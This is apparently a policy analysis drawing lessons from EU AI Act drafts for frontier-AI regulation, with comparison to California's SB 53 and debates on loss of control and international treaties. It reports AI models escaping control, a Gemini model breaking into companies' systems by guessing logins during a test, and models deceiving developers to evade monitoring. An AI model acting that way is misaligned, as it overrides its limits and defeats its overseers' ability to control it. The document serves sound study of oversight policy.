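Governments outside the EU are writing rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and members of the European Parliament are arguing about whether to revise the EU's rules. The EU drafts suggest four lessons for both groups. These lessons are based on about ten texts from one legislature, and each has exceptions that affect how drafters should apply it.

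### Warnings and duties

Parliament removed Mady Delvaux's 2016 warning about human survival, which no numbered paragraph depended on. The expert group's account of self-improving AI, which supported only a request for research, disappeared within four months. The phrase about "issues of control" survived in 2023 in a law whose Article 55 gives developers a duty to address those issues. These cases might suggest that lawmakers will cut a warning about the distant future unless they tie it to a duty that someone can carry out now.

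Other cases don't fit. Parliament's demand for corrigible models was a duty that developers could have started work on at once, but negotiators dropped it. Parliament kept the statement that AI might surpass humans, even though it required nothing of anyone. A duty may even make a sentence more likely to be cut, because it gives companies a reason to lobby against it.

Including a duty in a law therefore does little to prevent a warning from being removed, but if both stay in the text, the duty gives the warning legal effect. Without the duty in Article 55, a court would have nothing to interpret in the light of the warning in recital 110, so a drafter who can keep only one of the two should keep the duty.

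Members of the European Parliament still write about superhuman AI without asking developers to prepare for it. In June 2026, Guzenina, Picierno, Negrescu and colleagues asked Parliament's leaders for a permanent committee on AI and robotics (*Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The 45 signatories mention AGI and "eventually artificial superintelligence" as goals in a contest between the United States and China, but they do not mention that people might lose control of such systems or propose any new duty for the companies building them.

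### What a neutral term achieves

The term "systemic risk" let negotiators agree on heavier duties without agreeing on which danger justified them. They left experts and officials to decide whether loss of control counts as a systemic risk. Gstrein and colleagues make a similar point about the Act's definition of general-purpose AI systems, which they expect to need more interpretation. They suggest that its flexibility may have been "the deciding factor for the legislators".

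Whether the neutral term won votes is less clear. Only 28 members voted against Parliament's stricter 2023 position, and 46 voted against the final Act, so most members evidently did not need softer wording. If the term helped, it helped persuade governments such as France's and Germany's, but a threshold that spared their companies probably helped more.

Leaving the meaning open may also have produced a better text. The legislators wrote only of "unintended issues of control". In the Code of Practice, that phrase became a named risk with a list of causes. The Commission now shares that reading. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's statement that developers must deal with potential loss of control "across the entire lifecycle of the model".

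But officials can also soften an interpretation, and they need staff to enforce it. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, so it has little more than one safety official per company. The Digital Omnibus also makes the Office responsible for more of the products that companies build on their own models, according to a European Parliament summary. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks "the political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately".

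### California's SB 53

California's legislators named the danger themselves. Their Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, gives the definition of "catastrophic risk". It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of three kinds:

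- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

An analysis by the California State Assembly gives the third item in the same words. Because these words are part of an operative definition, a developer cannot dismiss them as background. It can still argue that an escape is not foreseeable, or that the damage would be too small. If it expected an escaped model to do $200 million of damage and hurt nobody, the danger would not count as a catastrophic risk in California. The AI Act has no such minimum, though a developer could argue that an escape would not spread "across the value chain".

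| | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Where loss of control appears | In a recital, and in the voluntary code | In the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Models presumed or defined to be covered | Above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Models used only inside the company | Disputed | Large developers must assess the risk and normally send the state a summary every three months |
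| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| What officials can demand | Information, access to the model, changes to reduce risk, withdrawal or recall | The required reports, with civil penalties for violations |

The framework duty in California's SB 53 applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must explain how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around their oversight, and how they secure the weights of unreleased models. A California official might therefore learn that a company's internal model has been evading its monitors, but could not use SB 53 to order the company to switch the model off. An EU official has stronger powers over a model on the market, but might first have to establish that the AI Act applies to an internal one.

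Neither law clearly requires an incident report when a model escapes without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's research model apparently did in September 2026. SB 53 treats loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The state is more likely to learn of such an escape from the quarterly summary.

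Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act states that AI may surpass humans. In both cases, legislators could impose duties on developers without settling that question.

### Thresholds and forecasts

Officials can keep a threshold up to date more easily than legislators can correct a prediction. The Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law, whereas the expert group's phrase "very distant future" remains in its draft. This is a reason for drafters to leave out forecasts and rely on numbers and lists that officials can revise.

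Officials can also revise a threshold in the wrong direction. If the Commission raised the training-compute threshold to 10²⁶ floating-point operations, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to pose a systemic risk, although the model would be no safer. An adjustable list can also be too narrow. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, officials could not have added a model to Annex III, the list of high-risk AI systems, simply for being very capable.

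California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, from January 2027, on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The legislature must pass any change, which is slower than the EU's method but makes it harder to weaken the rule quietly. SB 53 also counts the computing used after the main training run, so a model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations in its main run and 4 × 10²⁵ in later reinforcement learning would cross the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

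A threshold determines when a company's duties begin but, unlike a prediction, gives no reason to prepare for models that nobody has built yet. It would be better to keep forecasts out of the law but require someone to publish one every year, so that a mistaken forecast would last only until the next one. The Code of Practice already has a similar requirement for companies, which must forecast when they will have more dangerous models.

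### Rules that start with a sale

If people can lose control of a model during development, a duty that begins when the company sells it comes too late. Incidents in 2026 support that premise. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported similar cases.

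The Commission says its rules already cover this stage. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts do not yet agree on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, sees a problem even where the powers apply, because a company can say it has shut down one model and is now using another. Pandit wants regulators to specify what they could require instead, such as keeping a model off the internet until its developer has fixed the fault.

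There is a good argument for applying the law from the point of sale. Most of the leading developers are American, and EU inspectors cannot enter data centres in the United States, but the Commission can keep a product off the European market. A law that covered every experiment would also burden universities, whose research the AI Act deliberately exempts.

The EU could use the same leverage to influence what happens before a sale, by refusing to let a company sell a new model unless it showed how it had tested and contained the unreleased models that came before. A computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations would exempt nearly all universities, since few could afford a training run that large. A law can apply from the start of training, as SB 53 does by covering anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. But California has an advantage here because several of the companies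 are based there.

### Proposals from Parliament and outside

Officials who defend the AI Act now describe the danger much as its critics do. In August 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, warned that AI could escape human control (The Express Tribune, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*, 2026). In October she called the existing rules adequate for rogue AI agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen promised in September to bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology, but a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

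Maxime Fournes, the head of the campaign group PauseAI, made the clearest statement that the Act was not built for superintelligence. He told members of Parliament in February 2026 that it "was not designed to address the existential risk" from the race to build such systems. PauseAI's own account, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, quotes several members who shared the worry, but does not quote any of them as saying that the Act was not designed for this risk. Ondřej Kolář wanted to regulate the pace of development, Saskia Bricmont saw growing support for a moratorium, and Benifei called loss of control a real threat.

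Axel Voss, who in 2016 proposed deleting Delvaux's warning about control, has changed position the most. By September 2026 Voss was complaining that the Commission reacted too slowly to AI's security risks, according to Haberler's *AP'li Voss, AB Komisyonunun yapay zeka güvenlik risklerine yanıt veremediğini söyledi* (2026). In a debate on 22 October, Voss proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory tests before AI systems reach the market. In the same debate, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, asked for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would bind the United States and China, according to Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026).

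Several members also want to revive the directive on AI liability that the Commission withdrew in 2025. Benifei argues that fines punish companies without compensating anyone. If the July break-in had cost Hugging Face money, for example, a fine on OpenAI would not have repaid it. Liability arises from harm, so in principle it could apply before a model is sold. But Gori points out that the EU's product liability rules let a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will, so a company could use losing control of a model as a defence. The Commission says national governments blocked the directive, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the parties that usually support von der Leyen.

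The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers want the existing law enforced and developed further. Their joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, November 2026), argues that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". It proposes letting low-risk uses of AI advance faster, but requiring stronger testing and oversight for systems that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. According to Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), scientific advisers have also called for closer oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

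Some campaigners and legislators outside the EU want to ban superintelligent AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain, and *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues against waiting for another "warning shot". More than 70 British lawmakers have supported a ban, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Because a ban would have to apply before anyone had built such a system, its drafters would need a test for superintelligence that works during training, and no EU text contains one.

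### The case against more EU rules

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, accused the Greens and Socialists in the October debate of living on a "different planet". Kokalari argues that Europe cannot shape global rules for a technology that others develop, and that more regulation will leave its companies further behind. Sceptical members also point out that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Parliament had shown some sympathy for lighter rules when it adopted its position on the Omnibus by 569 votes to 45, according to its own announcement.

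When an American company announces a dangerous new model, some members of the European Parliament would rather get access to it, or build a European equivalent, than pass another rule. In a debate about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, the Czech Green Markéta Gregorová wanted the EU to obtain access "at any cost and as quickly as possible", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. Access would help Europeans find weaknesses in their own networks before attackers did, but it would not help much if the developer lost control of the model.

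Kokalari's argument is stronger against the rules for high-risk products than against Article 55. Thousands of smaller European companies may have to document a hiring tool or a medical device, but only developers of the most capable models, mostly American companies, have to assess loss of control. Weakening Article 55 would save European industry little for now, though a European company that caught up with the leaders would also have to comply.

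Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive, calls the Act a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT. Its original structure did predate ChatGPT, but negotiators wrote Article 55 a year after ChatGPT's release. Clegg also thinks AI companies should not be left to assess their own safety, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*.

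The other option is to leave the gravest risks to an international agreement, since a model that escaped in California could do damage in Europe whatever EU law required. On 12 November 2026, Parliament called for such an agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Twelve days later, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a similar appeal from the head of the United Nations.

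The main obstacle is the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. In February 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Fournes replied that American administrations change and that Europe has leverage, because the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But withholding those machines would be far more drastic than anything in the AI Act, and the United States could retaliate.

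Governments that wanted a treaty would still have to agree on what its inspectors should look for. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but no comparable measurement shows whether a model will resist its developer. Treaty inspectors would need tests of models, access to unreleased ones and a record of past escapes. The AI Office has only begun to ask companies for such information. If the EU stopped asking while it waited for a treaty, inspectors would have less information when they started.
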